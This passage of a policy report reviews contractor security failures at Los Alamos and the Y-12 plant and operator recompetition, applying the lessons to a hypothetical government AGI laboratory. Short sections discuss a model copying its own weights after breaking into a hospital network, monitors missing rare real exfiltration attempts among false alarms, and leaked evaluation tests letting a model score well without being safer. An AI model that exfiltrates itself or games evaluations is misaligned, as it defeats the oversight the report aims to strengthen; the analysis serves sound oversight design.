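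The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board was more cautious about the harm. It found that in most cases the evidence did not prove espionage, and it criticized politicians for presenting possible damage as probable disaster. It also defended the laboratories' use of foreign scientists. Its proposal to move the weapons programs into a more independent agency led Congress to create NNSA.

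### The missing hard drives

In May 2000, as a wildfire approached the laboratory, staff went to a vault to secure two hard drives and found them gone. The drives held information for the emergency team that would disarm a stolen or improvised nuclear weapon. The laboratory took about three weeks to tell the department. In June, searchers found the drives behind a photocopier, in an area already searched.

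The university was responsible for the vault, and the department was responsible for the rules on access and tracking its contents. GAO reviewed those rules the following year, according to Friedman's *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, a 2006 report by the department's inspector general. It found that Los Alamos and Sandia had followed the department's access requirements, but that these were so vague that some managers justified access person by person, while others gave hundreds of staff long-term blanket approval for everything in a vault or computer system. An operator could therefore comply fully while knowing little about which staff needed access.

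The reforms that followed also suffered from poor communication between the department and its operators. In 2002 GAO reported that contractor officials at one national laboratory received computer security instructions from several federal offices, often by word of mouth or through postings on a website. Staff weren't sure which rules they had to follow.

Investigators found no evidence of espionage and never established who had moved the drives. Prosecutors brought no charges, and the university kept its contract.

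### The disks that never existed

On July 7, 2004, the laboratory reported that two classified computer disks were missing. A week later a laser partially blinded a student who wasn't wearing the required eye protection. Laboratory officials said that employees had ignored procedures in both cases and then tried to cover up what had happened. On July 16 the director suspended all work except activities he considered critical.

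GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) explains that the two disks never existed, that the inventory listed numbers for them by mistake, and that the responsible employees later falsified the records to hide the error.

The university had to keep the inventory accurate and report losses, but it was less clear who could close the laboratory. NNSA at first questioned whether the director had the authority, then decided that the contract allowed it. NNSA's site manager, who had arrived in April, had already talked with the laboratory about a series of smaller, targeted shutdowns to improve safety, but they had not agreed on a plan by July.

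Managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities. Nearly all of the 341 low-risk ones, such as office work, had resumed by mid-August. Most of the 18 most hazardous resumed between October and February, and some work did not fully return to normal until May 2005.

Nobody knows what the shutdown cost. The laboratory estimated $121 million, and NNSA estimated a maximum of $370 million. GAO found neither figure accurate because the laboratory had not recorded how much time its staff spent on the shutdown. The two methods differed mainly in how they treated units that had partly reopened. If a unit spent $10,000 a day on labor, 40% of it on low-risk work, the laboratory counted $6,000 a day as a shutdown cost once the low-risk work resumed, while NNSA counted the full $10,000 until all work had resumed. NNSA also included $154 million for administration and other support.

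The government reimbursed almost all of the cost. NNSA challenged only $14.3 million, including $8 million in pay for the first two days, and had not settled the matter by November 2005. GAO considered the reimbursement reasonable, partly because NNSA officials had taken part in every important decision. Their involvement was good oversight, but it also left the agency with little basis for refusing to pay. The laboratory dismissed several employees.

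Scientists complained that the shutdown punished thousands of people for the mistakes of a few, and that the shutdown and the new rules damaged research without improving security. Some of the damage is documented. Sandia could not build 300 weapon components, at $75,000 each, because Los Alamos could not supply a part. Los Alamos sent visiting researchers home from its magnet laboratory and canceled a training course for international nuclear inspectors, some of whom then went to work without it. But managers reported that almost all the major programs had recovered by the end of September 2005.

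The complaint also predated the shutdown. An internal report in 2001 had found that employees saw excessive safety and security requirements as an obstacle to their science. Laboratory officials thought this attitude was the real problem, because staff knew the rules and considered them unnecessary. Both sides may have been right. The laboratory reduced its stock of classified disks and drives from more than 80,000 in late 2003 to about 20,000, and put those in 20 guarded libraries. But two years later a worker took classified information home without using any of the inventoried disks or drives.

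### The files in the drug raid

On October 17, 2006, police investigating drugs at a home in Los Alamos found a flash drive with images of classified documents, along with several hundred printed pages. The drive and pages belonged to a former employee of a laboratory subcontractor, who had scanned old weapons documents in a secure room to make a searchable archive. She later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor and said she had taken the files home to catch up on work.

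A new operator, Los Alamos National Security, had taken over from the university on June 1, in the middle of the project. Friedman considered the worker's own violations the root cause, but he also found serious failures by the operators and the department.

The university had left the USB ports open on the classified computers in the room, seven years after the Secretary of Energy ordered the laboratory to make such copying physically impossible. The laboratory had bought locking racks for its computers after an earlier incident, but managers decided that machines inside vaults didn't need them. Locked racks would most likely have prevented the copying. The worker could also use a classified printer that she didn't need for her job. The official responsible for security on that network covered about 150 users spread over 22 square miles and delegated most of the work to people the official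 considered inexperienced. The official had never heard of the scanning project.

The department had the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff to review the laboratory's classified computer systems. They approved security plans without ever visiting to check that the plans were accurate. A more thorough independent inspection, normally due every two years, had not taken place in about four years. Officials had sent the 1999 order about ports to three laboratories but never wrote it into department or NNSA policy.

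The laboratory and NNSA shared responsibility for other failures. A laboratory official said that someone at NNSA had told staff to leave printers and scanners out of security plans, but that person denied it. The laboratory's purchasing staff required the subcontractor to bring its own scanners, although NNSA policy prohibited connecting privately owned equipment to the classified network. In the spring of 2006, laboratory engineers discussed the danger of the open ports in emails that they copied to NNSA's site office, but the ports stayed open.

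The change of operator made it even harder to assign responsibility. Everyone had an explanation, and most of the explanations were at least partly true. Los Alamos National Security listed computer security as a problem it had inherited and could not afford to fix quickly, because the university had not carried out most of NNSA's guidance. Laboratory officials said they lacked the money to carry it out. In September 2006 the directors of all three weapons laboratories warned that a planned 30% cut in computer security funding would put classified networks at risk.

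The room where the worker copied the files also housed a library of classified disks and drives. Staff could account for every item in the library, but someone could use an open port to copy files onto a new drive that was not in the inventory. Inventory checks had led to a false alarm in 2004 over two disks that didn't exist, and they could not detect the copying in 2006.

### The penalties of 2007

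In January 2007 the Secretary of Energy, Samuel Bodman, dismissed NNSA's head, Linton Brooks, over repeated security failures. These included the Los Alamos case and a hacker's theft of personal data on 1,502 workers, whom NNSA had not told for about ten months. Officials this senior rarely lose their jobs over a contractor's failure. The dismissal contradicts the simplest version of the accountability-gap argument, in which nobody in government or at the contractor faces consequences, although Brooks was several levels removed from the open ports at Los Alamos.

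In July the department proposed a $3 million penalty for the university, the largest in the department's history, and $300,000 for Los Alamos National Security. Its investigators had concluded that poor management by each operator was a central cause of the breach, according to Government Technology.

SC Media's *Los Alamos breach to cost University of California $2.8 million* reports that the university first denied breaking the rules, arguing that the worker was a subcontractor's employee. It also argued that it was not solely responsible, because the operator had changed. According to the student newspaper Daily Nexus, the department replied that in March 2006, while the university was still in charge, it had asked for the ports to be fixed. NNSA (2007) confirmed the $3 million penalty in September. In December the university agreed to pay $2.8 million, gave up its right to challenge the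 penalty in court and accepted responsibility.

The laboratory cost about $2 billion a year to run, so $2.8 million was roughly half a day's spending. Daily Nexus reported that the university said it would pay from the revenue it earned under the laboratory contract. The university was also a parent organization of its successor, Los Alamos National Security, so it still helped run the laboratory it had failed to secure. The successor's $300,000 was less than 1% of the annual fee available under its contract.

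Whether the university had to pay a penalty depended on the kind of violation. In February 2007 the Department of Energy cited it for safety failures that would have cost it $1.1 million, but a statute waived the payment (*Enforcement Letter, Los Alamos National Security, LLC*, 2007). The university faced a much larger loss when the department, partly because of earlier security failures, opened the Los Alamos contract to rival bidders.

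The fines did not immediately change how the department paid for security. In June 2008, GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* found that the annual evaluation plans still did too little to reward lasting improvements and that the new operator's assurance system was not fully in place.

### What carries over to model weights

Suppose a subcontractor's technician at the hypothetical AGI laboratory plugs a portable drive into an unlocked server and copies the model weights. An inventory the next morning would show every chip and disk in place. The laboratory would learn of the theft only if it had logged the copying, or if the weights turned up elsewhere, as the Los Alamos files did in a drug raid.

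Much of the experience at Los Alamos applies directly to an AGI project. The project would need to control the places where data can leave, such as ports, printers and network connections, and limit access to people whose work requires it. The person who grants access shouldn't also check it. At Los Alamos, a partial survey found that 62% of the staff responsible for securing classified systems could be supervising their own work. Federal staff would have to inspect the machines as well as the paperwork. The contract should also specify who must fix a known weakness when the operator changes, and by what date.

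A model's size is one difference that helps the defender. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes. Copying it over a connection limited to ten megabytes a second would take more than two days, which gives a security team time to notice. The connection limit doesn't help against the technician, who could carry a two-terabyte drive out in a pocket.

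Other differences make weights harder to protect. Scientists can use weapons codes on an isolated network, but a model is most useful when many people and programs can reach it, so its weights have to be on machines that handle requests all day. Stolen weights are also easier to exploit, because anyone with enough computers can run them, while weapons codes mainly help a country that already has nuclear material and engineers. The model may also have access to the laboratory's systems. The model in the invented case broke into a hospital group's network, so it could conceivably copy its own weights, and neither background checks nor the threat of prosecution would stop it.

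The law might also be weaker. The 2007 penalties were based on rules for classified information. If nobody had classified the weights, those rules probably wouldn't apply, and the department would have to write its own penalty into the contract. At a laboratory that spends $10 billion a year, a fine equal to the same share of the budget as the university's would be about $14 million. That is 14% of the operator's maximum fee, and small compared with the value of the model.

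The scientists' complaint might carry more weight at an AGI laboratory. A nuclear weapons designer has few other potential employers in the United States, whereas an AI researcher who finds the rules pointless can leave for a private company within weeks. A months-long shutdown could also put the project far behind its competitors, so the operator and the department would be reluctant to order one, even when they had good reason to.

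## The 2012 break-in at Y-12

In July 2012, three peace activists cut their way into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, which makes uranium parts for nuclear weapons. They reached the building that holds the country's main store of highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a bomb. Unlike the people who copied secret files at Los Alamos, who already had access to them, the activists were outsiders. One company ran the site and its security equipment, and another supplied the guards, so the case helps show how much harm comes from dividing duties between contractors.

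### The night of July 28

Y-12 covers 811 acres and had about 500 guards, according to Oak Ridge Today's *WSI Oak Ridge pledges to help B&W Y-12 during security transition* (2012). The site planned to spend about $150 million on security that year.

The activists were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two Army veterans, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed. They reached the uranium building at around 4:20 a.m., where they spray-painted slogans, splashed blood, hung banners, sang hymns and struck a corner of the building with small hammers. These details come from *USA v. Megan Rice* (2015), the ruling on their convictions by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The activists stayed outside the building and caused about $8,000 of damage.

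The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), published a month later, examines the guards' response. Several alarms went off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer inside the building checked the fences with a movable camera. NNSA's procedures allowed this only if the camera was locked in position, because an intruder can watch where a moving camera points and avoid it. The camera showed the activists cutting through the fences, but the officer missed them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Officers also assumed the people hammering on the wall were maintenance workers, who often turned up at night without warning.

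The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle briefly to take a supervisor's phone call. He told investigators that he noticed the activists only when they walked up and surrendered. He didn't draw his weapon, and he let them wander and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor came.

Two pieces of equipment might have changed the outcome if they had been working. A fixed camera covering this part of the fence had been out of service for about six months. Another security feature, which the public report doesn't identify, would probably have detected the activists as soon as they entered the fenced zone. Nobody knew how long it had not been working, because staff had tested it only by checking that it sent a feed.

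### Two contractors and one owner

B&W Y-12, a company led by Babcock & Wilcox, held the management and operating contract. It ran the plant, and it maintained and tested the cameras and alarms. WSI Oak Ridge had supplied the guards since 2000 under its own contract with NNSA. Neither company worked for the other, so only NNSA had authority over both.

This division had caused trouble before. In 2006 the inspector general found that B&W had installed 90 concrete barriers with gun ports too small for the sights on the guards' weapons. The guard company had a chance to correct the measurements before construction but did not.

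WSI and B&W disagreed more seriously about an $85 million project to replace Y-12's security systems. WSI raised many concerns and in some cases recommended a delay. The two companies set up a joint group, which found that several of the problems were significant for security and needed to be solved. B&W's project manager then decided that many of them could wait, and after the break-in he could not say exactly how many B&W had dealt with.

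NNSA's local staff could have settled the matter, but they believed they were not supposed to step in. They told investigators that under the contractor assurance system, the operator's own system for finding and fixing its failures, they "could no longer intervene" to get equipment repaired. One official had instructions to evaluate whether the contractors accomplished the mission, not how they did it.

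This policy, which critics called "eyes on, hands off", grew out of reforms in 2009 and 2010 meant to free contractors from excessive federal oversight. At the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), Deputy Secretary Daniel Poneman said that staff had misinterpreted the reforms, which aimed to replace paperwork with performance tests. An NNSA official had insisted a month earlier that the policy never applied to security. But about a week before the break-in, the head of NNSA's weapons programs had said that "eyes on, hands off" oversight of the laboratories and plants had been his aspiration for years, so local staff had good reason for any misunderstanding.

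### Known faults

B&W and the federal office both received a daily list of broken security equipment, but neither worked out whether the faults together left part of the site exposed.

B&W had classified the cameras as "security significant", one step below "critical", so repairs could wait. NNSA's Pantex plant classified its cameras as critical. The Department of Energy required sites to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but NNSA's own policy set no time limit. A senior B&W official said that the target was five to ten days, then conceded that this was only a goal. Technicians had to install the new security systems as well as repair the old ones, with no extra staff.

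When equipment failed, Y-12 relied on compensatory measures, such as sending a guard to look whenever an alarm sounded near a broken camera. Such measures can work for a few days, but some at Y-12 lasted for months, and frequent false alarms made guards less likely to take any particular alarm seriously. An NNSA security official thought this combination may have made the guards complacent. Until August 2012, nobody could easily check how often false alarms occurred, because the new alarm system didn't make the figures readily available.

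NNSA's spending decisions also mattered. During construction of the uranium building, which finished in 2008, NNSA dropped plans for an extra barrier that would have slowed intruders. Officials disagreed about whether it did this to save money or because the building was strong enough without the barrier. In December 2011, NNSA told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget. WSI then ended nightly patrols inside the site and reduced its roving patrols. It also planned to cut 70 jobs, but canceled the cuts after the break-in.

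### The ratings and the fee

NNSA's headquarters saw very little of this. The local office's quarterly reports drew on the contractors' self-assessments, and headquarters based its high security ratings on those reports. Senior officials considered Y-12 one of their better sites. For fiscal year 2011, B&W received an Excellent rating and $51.2 million of a possible $55.2 million in fees, according to ExchangeMonitor's *B&W Y-12 Earns $51.2M in Fee, 'Excellent' Rating for FY 2011*.

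NNSA rated B&W's security Unsatisfactory in its *Performance Evaluation Report* for fiscal year 2012, which ended two months after the break-in. NNSA acknowledged that many of its own reviews that year had found a "highly effective security program". Security was part of a broader category called operations, and NNSA wrote that the break-in alone would have cost B&W the whole fee for that category. But it rated operations Satisfactory because B&W had responded well in the last two months of the year and done acceptable work in other areas.

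B&W earned $35.9 million of a possible $60.9 million in fees, or 59%. Huotari (2013), in *Security breach costs B&W Y-12 $12.2 million*, reports that the breach accounted for $12.2 million of the $25 million B&W did not earn. That amount included all of the fee for security and a separate $10 million deduction. If those two items make up the whole amount, the fee for security was about $2.2 million, less than 4% of what B&W could earn at a site that stores bomb-grade uranium.

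B&W lost much of the rest for other reasons. NNSA also rated B&W's work on the new uranium processing facility Unsatisfactory, after designers found that the equipment would not fit in the building.

### Who bore the consequences

The guard company, WSI, lost its contract. NNSA first made it a subcontractor to B&W, then recommended in September 2012 that B&W dismiss it. At the same time, NNSA extended B&W's own contract, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Federal officials recommend WSI contract termination, extend B&W Y-12 contract* (2012). B&W took over the guards directly. It had said it would offer jobs to those on active duty, Oak Ridge Today reports, so most of them could stay. B&W later lost the competition for a combined contract to run Y-12 and Pantex, but NNSA said the break-in had not been the deciding factor.

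B&W announced that it had replaced several of its security leaders (Oak Ridge Today, *B&W Y-12 will terminate WSI Oak Ridge security contract*, 2012). Poneman testified that the department had also removed senior federal managers from their positions at headquarters and at the site, though they were not necessarily dismissed. At a congressional hearing in February 2013, a House member complained that only a few guards had lost their jobs, while federal security officials had moved to other posts.

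The activists received the harshest punishment. Prosecutors first charged them with damaging property and trespassing, a misdemeanor. When they refused to plead guilty, prosecutors replaced the trespassing charge with sabotage, which carries up to 20 years in prison. A jury convicted them, and the judge sentenced Walli and Boertje-Obed to 62 months and Rice to 35.

In May 2015 the Sixth Circuit voted two to one to reverse the sabotage convictions. The law required an intent to interfere with national defense, which the majority took to mean the country's ability to wage war or defend itself. The government had closed Y-12 for 15 days to investigate its own security failures but didn't show that the closure had weakened the nuclear arsenal. The convictions for damaging property stood. Bradley (2015), in *Court Overturns Sabotage Convictions for Y-12 Protestors*, expected the three to go free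 because they had already served enough time.

### The leaked test

A month after the break-in, the department sent inspectors to test the guards. On the night of August 29 an inspector found a copy of the next day's written test, with the answers, in the patrol vehicle of the WSI supervisor escorting him.

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) describes how the test reached the guards. The inspectors had emailed it to B&W and the local federal office to check that the questions suited Y-12. B&W forwarded it to a WSI manager, who sent it to two officers. One of them described it at a staff meeting as a set of revised practice questions and emailed it to the shift captains, who passed it down. His email warned that guards should not have the questions "in hand during an audit". WSI later fired him over an altered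 copy of the email that lacked this phrase, although he said he had printed that version by mistake.

Everyone at WSI denied any intent to cheat. The investigators had no direct evidence against them but found the denials hard to believe, since the document had the word "test" at the top. In a 2004 report, the investigators had described an earlier case in which two guards saw computer simulations of an exercise in advance. While looking into that case, they heard of similar conduct at Oak Ridge going back to the mid-1980s.

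The inspectors had involved the contractors because federal officials often lacked the knowledge to review such a test. The federal security official at Y-12 who received the test said it wasn't his role to comment on it. NNSA blamed a contractor official for mishandling the test and denied that its own approach to oversight had contributed. The contractor official did mishandle it, but B&W would have had less reason to see the questions if someone in the government had been able to check them.

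### Too little oversight or too many contractors

Dividing security between two companies did some harm. Guards often didn't learn that a camera was broken until they tried to use it, and the company that depended on the new alarm system could not make B&W fix it. NNSA quickly put both parts of security under B&W.

But most of the failures that night happened inside one company or the other. B&W was responsible for the broken camera, the repair backlog and the inadequate equipment tests, while WSI's officers silenced the alarm and ignored the hammering. A single company could have made all of these mistakes. The merger also didn't prevent the leak of the test, because B&W itself forwarded it to WSI. According to POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, the inspector general later found that Y-12's new security systems still needed extensive re-engineering after more than $50 million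 of spending, though that project had begun under the old arrangement.

The division also had a benefit. WSI objected to parts of the new system before the break-in, and NNSA later agreed that the design did not meet its users' needs. Guards who worked for B&W might have found it harder to object.

Weak federal oversight explains more of the evidence, including why the repair backlog grew in full view of federal officials and why nobody ruled on WSI's objections. At Pantex, for comparison, federal officials had to approve compensatory measures. Sandra Finan, an Air Force general who led NNSA's review of its security organization, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the problems came from a lack of oversight "at every level". She had also found that middle managers suppressed warnings from their staff. A separate department review, quoted in ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing*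 (2023), concluded that poor oversight and assurance systems had "essentially blinded" NNSA's leaders.

This explanation calls for some caution because much of the support for it comes from auditors and members of Congress, whose own job is oversight. The hands-off policy also can't be the whole cause, since reviews in 1999, 2002 and 2005 found similar problems at NNSA or its predecessor before the policy existed.

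More inspections might not have helped. Department inspectors examined Y-12's alarms in May 2012 and found them very likely to detect an intruder. The alarms did go off during the July break-in, but the inspectors hadn't assessed whether anyone would respond properly. In testimony quoted in POGO's *Extensive Oversight of Nuclear Weapons Facilities Not Such Bad Idea After All*, GAO's Mark Gaffigan blamed "ineffective oversight". That explanation fits the evidence better than a shortage of oversight. Y-12 needed a federal official who understood how the faults combined and was willing to order repairs.

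### A separate guard or evaluator for AGI

Suppose the Department of Energy hires a second company to test models at the hypothetical AGI laboratory before the operator deploys them. The evaluator reports 40 concerns about a new model. The operator fixes 10 and classifies the other 30 as improvements for a later version, because fixing them now would delay deployment by two months.

If the department copied the arrangement at Y-12, the operator's decision would stand unless a federal official knew enough to overrule it. Without such an official, the department would be paying for warnings it couldn't use. Making the evaluator a subcontractor of the operator would end the dispute between them, but the evaluator might also stop giving warnings. The experience at Y-12 therefore favors keeping the evaluator separate and giving a federal official enough technical help to decide which side is right.

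The case for separation is weaker for guards. A guard needs to know every hour which cameras are broken and who is working on the site, and the operator has that information. An evaluator also needs the operator's cooperation, but can do much of its work without hourly updates. An agency could reasonably hire someone else to evaluate the models but let the operator guard the weights, provided that federal staff inspected the security equipment and the people using it.

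False alarms would be a problem for whoever guarded the model. Suppose software flags 500 of the model's actions as suspicious each day, and one in 10,000 of those is a real attempt to copy the weights or break into another network. The staff reviewing them would see a real attempt about once every 20 days, after dismissing nearly 10,000 harmless actions. They could easily miss it, as the officer at Y-12 missed the people on his screen.

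An evaluator would also have to keep its tests secret from the operator that trains the model. It might need the operator's engineers to check that a test runs properly, much as the inspectors at Y-12 asked B&W to check their questions. If the answers then got into the training data, even by accident, the model could score well without being any safer. The Y-12 inspectors were lucky to find a paper copy of their test in a vehicle, whereas evidence of a leak into training data would probably be in the operator's own files.

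## Recompetition and termination as sanctions on operators

After the Y-12 break-in, the guard company soon lost its contract, but B&W continued to run the plant for almost two years. An agency can legally remove an operator that fails, but this usually takes a year or more, and the new operator often shares a parent organization and nearly all its staff with the old one.

### The legal options

An agency can extend a failing operator's contract, let it expire or end it early. It lets the contract expire by not exercising the next option or not granting another award term (extra years that some operators earn through good ratings). When the contract runs out, the agency can extend it without competition or recompete it, which means opening it to bids from rivals and usually from the old operator too.

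Department of Energy rules headed *Award, renewal, and extension* limit a contract's first period to five years and its total length, including options, to ten. But award terms can extend a national laboratory's contract to 20 years, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016).

Federal purchasing rules require a review at least every five years. FindLaw's *Award, renewal, and extension* reproduces the criteria: the operator's performance, the effect of a change on safety and national defense, and whether qualified bidders are likely to compete. Under these rules, replacement is mainly a way to get better or cheaper work. An operator that performed badly can therefore keep its contract if nobody better seems likely to bid.

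Termination for convenience lets the government end a contract without proving that the contractor did anything wrong. Schwabe's *Part 17—Special Contracting Methods* (2025) reproduces an older passage of the purchasing rules that allows such termination on any contract, at any time, for all or part of the work.

To terminate a contract for default, the government must show that the operator failed to perform, and the operator can challenge that finding. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the financial difference between termination for default and termination for convenience is fairly small. The government pays allowable costs in both cases, though it reduces the fee after a default. It generally can't charge the operator for the extra cost of hiring a replacement, as it often can under a fixed-price contract. A default would harm the operator's record more than its finances, and agencies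 must consider that record in later competitions.

According to GAO's *Contract Reform*, the department has competed its laboratory contracts mostly when the operator was a for-profit company, the laboratory's mission had changed, or the operator had performed unsatisfactorily.

### What happens to the laboratory

When a new operator takes over, the government's buildings and equipment and most of the workforce stay in place, though the operator normally replaces the top managers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Award, renewal, and extension* (2002) lists the need for an orderly transfer of staff and work among the features of a management and operating contract.

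Pensions are more complicated because the old operator may have promised benefits that employees will draw for decades. The new operator usually takes over the existing plan or sets up a similar one, and the government reimburses its contributions. When the University of California gave up sole control of Los Alamos in 2006, employees could choose between a pension much like the university's and a package based more on savings accounts. Existing retirees stayed in the university's plan.

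Environmental permits often name both the department and the operator, so when the operator changes, regulators have to add the new company. If the software licenses don't allow a transfer, the new operator has to buy new ones.

These arrangements let dangerous work continue safely while the government replaces the operator. They also limit what replacing the operator can achieve, because most of the people whose habits caused the trouble keep their jobs.

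### Changes of operator since 1997

The table shows how long some of the main replacements took and which parent organizations had a share in both the old and the new operator.

| Site | Counted from | New operator took over | Time | Parents in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven | Termination, May 1997 | March 1998 | 10 months | None |
| Los Alamos | Decision to compete, April 2003 | June 2006 | 37 months | University of California |
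| Y-12 and Pantex | First award, January 2013 | July 2014 | 18 months | Bechtel |
| Los Alamos | Request for bids, October 2017 | November 2018 | About 12 months | University of California |
| Pantex | Decision to compete, mid-2020 | November 2024 | Over 4 years | SOC |
| Fermilab | Decision to compete, January 2023 | January 2025 | About 2 years | University of Chicago, Universities Research Association |
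| Jefferson Laboratory | Start of competition, February 2024 | June 2026 | 28 months | Southeastern Universities Research Association |

In January 1997 Brookhaven National Laboratory found that radioactive tritium had been leaking from a reactor's fuel pool into the groundwater, probably for years. The laboratory had put off drilling the wells that would have revealed the leak, and federal officials hadn't insisted on them. Energy Secretary Federico Peña, less than two months into the job, ended the contract of Associated Universities, a consortium of nine universities that had run the laboratory for 50 years. Battelle and the State University of New York at Stony Brook took over through a new company, but six of the nine universities received a role on its board.

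Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham decided in April 2003 to open the contract to run Los Alamos to competition, after security scandals and evidence of poor control over purchasing. Congress then pushed the department to seek bids for Los Alamos and four other laboratories, none of which had faced competition in 50 years. Three teams bid for Los Alamos. The University of California had been the sole operator, but became one of four owners of the winning bidder, Los Alamos National Security, alongside Bechtel and two other engineering companies.

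That contract could have lasted until 2026. GAO's *Review of the National Nuclear Security Administration Report on the Los Alamos* (2019) explains that the company failed to earn additional years because it missed safety requirements from fiscal year 2012 through 2015. Four teams bid for the next contract, and none of the losers protested. The winner was Triad. The university is again one of the operator's parent organizations, so it has had a part in running the laboratory under every operator since 1943.

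In January 2013 NNSA awarded a single $22 billion contract for the Y-12 and Pantex plants to Consolidated Nuclear Security (CNS), according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2015). Bechtel, a member of CNS, had also been a partner in B&W Y-12. A losing team that included B&W protested twice. After GAO upheld part of the first protest, NNSA reviewed the bids and chose CNS again. GAO rejected the second protest, and CNS took over in July 2014.

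In 2020 NNSA decided to replace CNS as the operator of Pantex and Y-12. In November 2021 it chose a team of two engineering companies, Fluor and Amentum, but losing bidders protested. In May 2022 NNSA canceled the award and decided to give each plant its own contract. PanTeXas Deterrence won Pantex in June 2024. One of its members, SOC, also belongs to CNS, and another, BWXT, is the successor to the B&W business that had lost Pantex ten years earlier. CNS still runs Y-12 under a contract that lasts until September 2027, according to the Department of Energy, so it may stay there for at least seven years after NNSA decided to replace it.

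The Department of Energy announced a competition for the Fermilab contract after criticizing the laboratory's management and the rising cost of its main neutrino project. The old operator's joint owners, the University of Chicago and the Universities Research Association, formed a new company, brought in two firms to help with operations, and won the contract.

The DOE Office of Science said it opened the Jefferson Laboratory contract to competition to improve contractor performance. Janney (2026) reports in *DOE awards $1.8B contract to LLC to manage Jefferson Lab* that the department canceled the process in February 2025, weeks before the planned award, because parts of it did not match the new administration's priorities. The department gave the existing operator another 12 months and restarted the competition in July 2025. The Southeastern Universities Research Association, which already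 ran the laboratory through a subsidiary, won jointly with Virginia Tech.

### Los Alamos before and after 2006

The 2006 change of operator at Los Alamos is a useful test because the department sharply raised the fee and brought in industrial companies to improve management.

The university had earned less than $10 million a year, while its successor could have earned about $63 million in fiscal year 2014. The government also reimbursed the new company for New Mexico sales taxes, which the university, as a public body, had not paid. The change was worthwhile only if performance improved enough to justify the added cost.

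Ratings don't show whether performance improved under the new contract, because NNSA wrote new performance measures for it and the scores before and after 2006 aren't comparable. The new company fell short on safety for four years in a row, which is hard to reconcile with a large improvement. Low ratings were unusual at the time. GAO found only three cases across the department from 2006 to 2016 in which an operator received half or less of its available award and incentive fees.

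After the laboratory dealt with the breach discovered in October 2006, it had no publicly known loss of classified files on the scale of the earlier scandals. But in 2013 it suspended work at its main plutonium facility because of weak safeguards against an accidental chain reaction. The waste drum burst in 2014, and an electrical accident injured nine workers in 2015. Security arguably improved while safety got worse, but the new operator does not deserve all the credit or blame.

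The university had already started reducing the number of classified disks in 2003, and the department's orders after the 2006 breach would have bound any operator. The laboratory may also have been doing more hazardous work or reporting safety problems more fully. Most of the staff and many of the old buildings were the same.

Livermore is a rough comparison. Essentially the same four parent organizations took it over in 2007 and kept the contract long after they lost Los Alamos. If the choice of parent organizations largely determined performance, the two laboratories should have had similar records, but Los Alamos handles much more plutonium and so had more opportunities for a serious accident.

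### Evidence from other changes

The department has rarely checked whether changing operators works. GAO's 2016 review found no analysis of a major reorganization of contracts at Savannah River. At Hanford, the department replaced a single operating contract with several smaller ones and estimated savings of $615 million, or about 15%, but it didn't check whether sites that had kept their contracts made similar savings.

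NNSA said that putting Y-12 and Pantex under one contract had saved $80 million by March 2015 (Jacobson, 2015, *Y-12/Pantex Mgmt. Consolidation Has Already Saved $80M, NNSA Says*). GAO later found that officials had documented savings from job cuts and standardized benefits, but not the effect on other costs. NNSA has since given the two plants separate contracts again, so it presumably no longer considers the combination essential.

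NNSA spent about $14.8 million on the competition that led to the 2018 change of operator at Los Alamos, and expected the change to save $76.1 million over ten years. The first five years of the contract were worth about $11.3 billion, so the expected saving was roughly 0.3% of spending. NNSA didn't explain the assumptions behind its estimate. Its report to Congress also left out any expected improvement in safety culture, although GAO calls this a key reason for holding the competition.

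The most encouraging account comes from Brookhaven. When the department competed that contract again, for an award in December 2014, only the existing operator bid. Officials still called the competition a success because the operator had changed its leadership, reduced its fee and markedly improved its safety record after learning it would have to compete. These officials were judging a competition they had organized, but changes in leadership and fees are at least easy to verify.

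### Why the threat is weak

Few organizations can run a nuclear weapons plant or a large physics laboratory. Of the department's 22 management and operating contracts in 2015, five had no competition and seven had a single bidder. These 12 contracts accounted for about half of the spending. Stanford University has run its accelerator laboratory since 1962 without ever facing a rival bid, and it owns the land the laboratory stands on.

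Competition has been stronger for some NNSA sites. GAO reported that five companies responded when NNSA competed the Nevada test site. But GAO's *Department of Energy Contracting* (2023) found that in large competitions from 2015 to 2020, a median of three organizations, alone or in teams, bid for each management and operating contract, compared with eight for other large contracts. The same companies also tend to appear on several teams. People in the industry call each other "competimates" because companies that compete for one site are often partners at another. A parent company that loses one laboratory may keep a share of two others, and it may be reluctant to attack a rival it hopes to work with next year.

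Bidding is also expensive and slow. The department said in 2009 that a bid typically cost $3 million to $5 million. Companies must name their proposed managers in the bid, and some complained that they couldn't offer the same people elsewhere while they waited for a decision. The department took a median of 21 weeks to evaluate bids, and took 38 in one case.

A losing bidder can then ask GAO to review the award. A prompt protest normally stops work on the new contract for up to 100 days, and the old operator stays in the meantime. If the agency has made a mistake, it may have to evaluate the bids again or start over. Between 2015 and 2020 the department canceled two other large awards, for cleanup work at Hanford and Savannah River, and had to repeat the Nevada competition after canceling the first award. Protests let outsiders check whether officials treated bidders fairly, but each one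 also gives the old operator more time.

The agency's dependence on the operator is probably the biggest obstacle. In one plan, the department treated federal employees' inability to run a laboratory as evidence that it had no alternative to another operating contract. A 2013 study cited by GAO found that NNSA spending averaged $287 million for each procurement employee who handled these contracts, compared with $9 million across the government. Employees with that workload have good reason to prefer to extend a contract rather than recompete it.

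Officials can also lose the chance to compete a contract by deciding too late. GAO's *The Department of Energy Needs Better Procedures for Selecting a Contractor To* describes this happening at Argonne, which then had two contractors. The department didn't schedule its decision early enough to hold a competition, so both kept their contract.

### The case that competition still works

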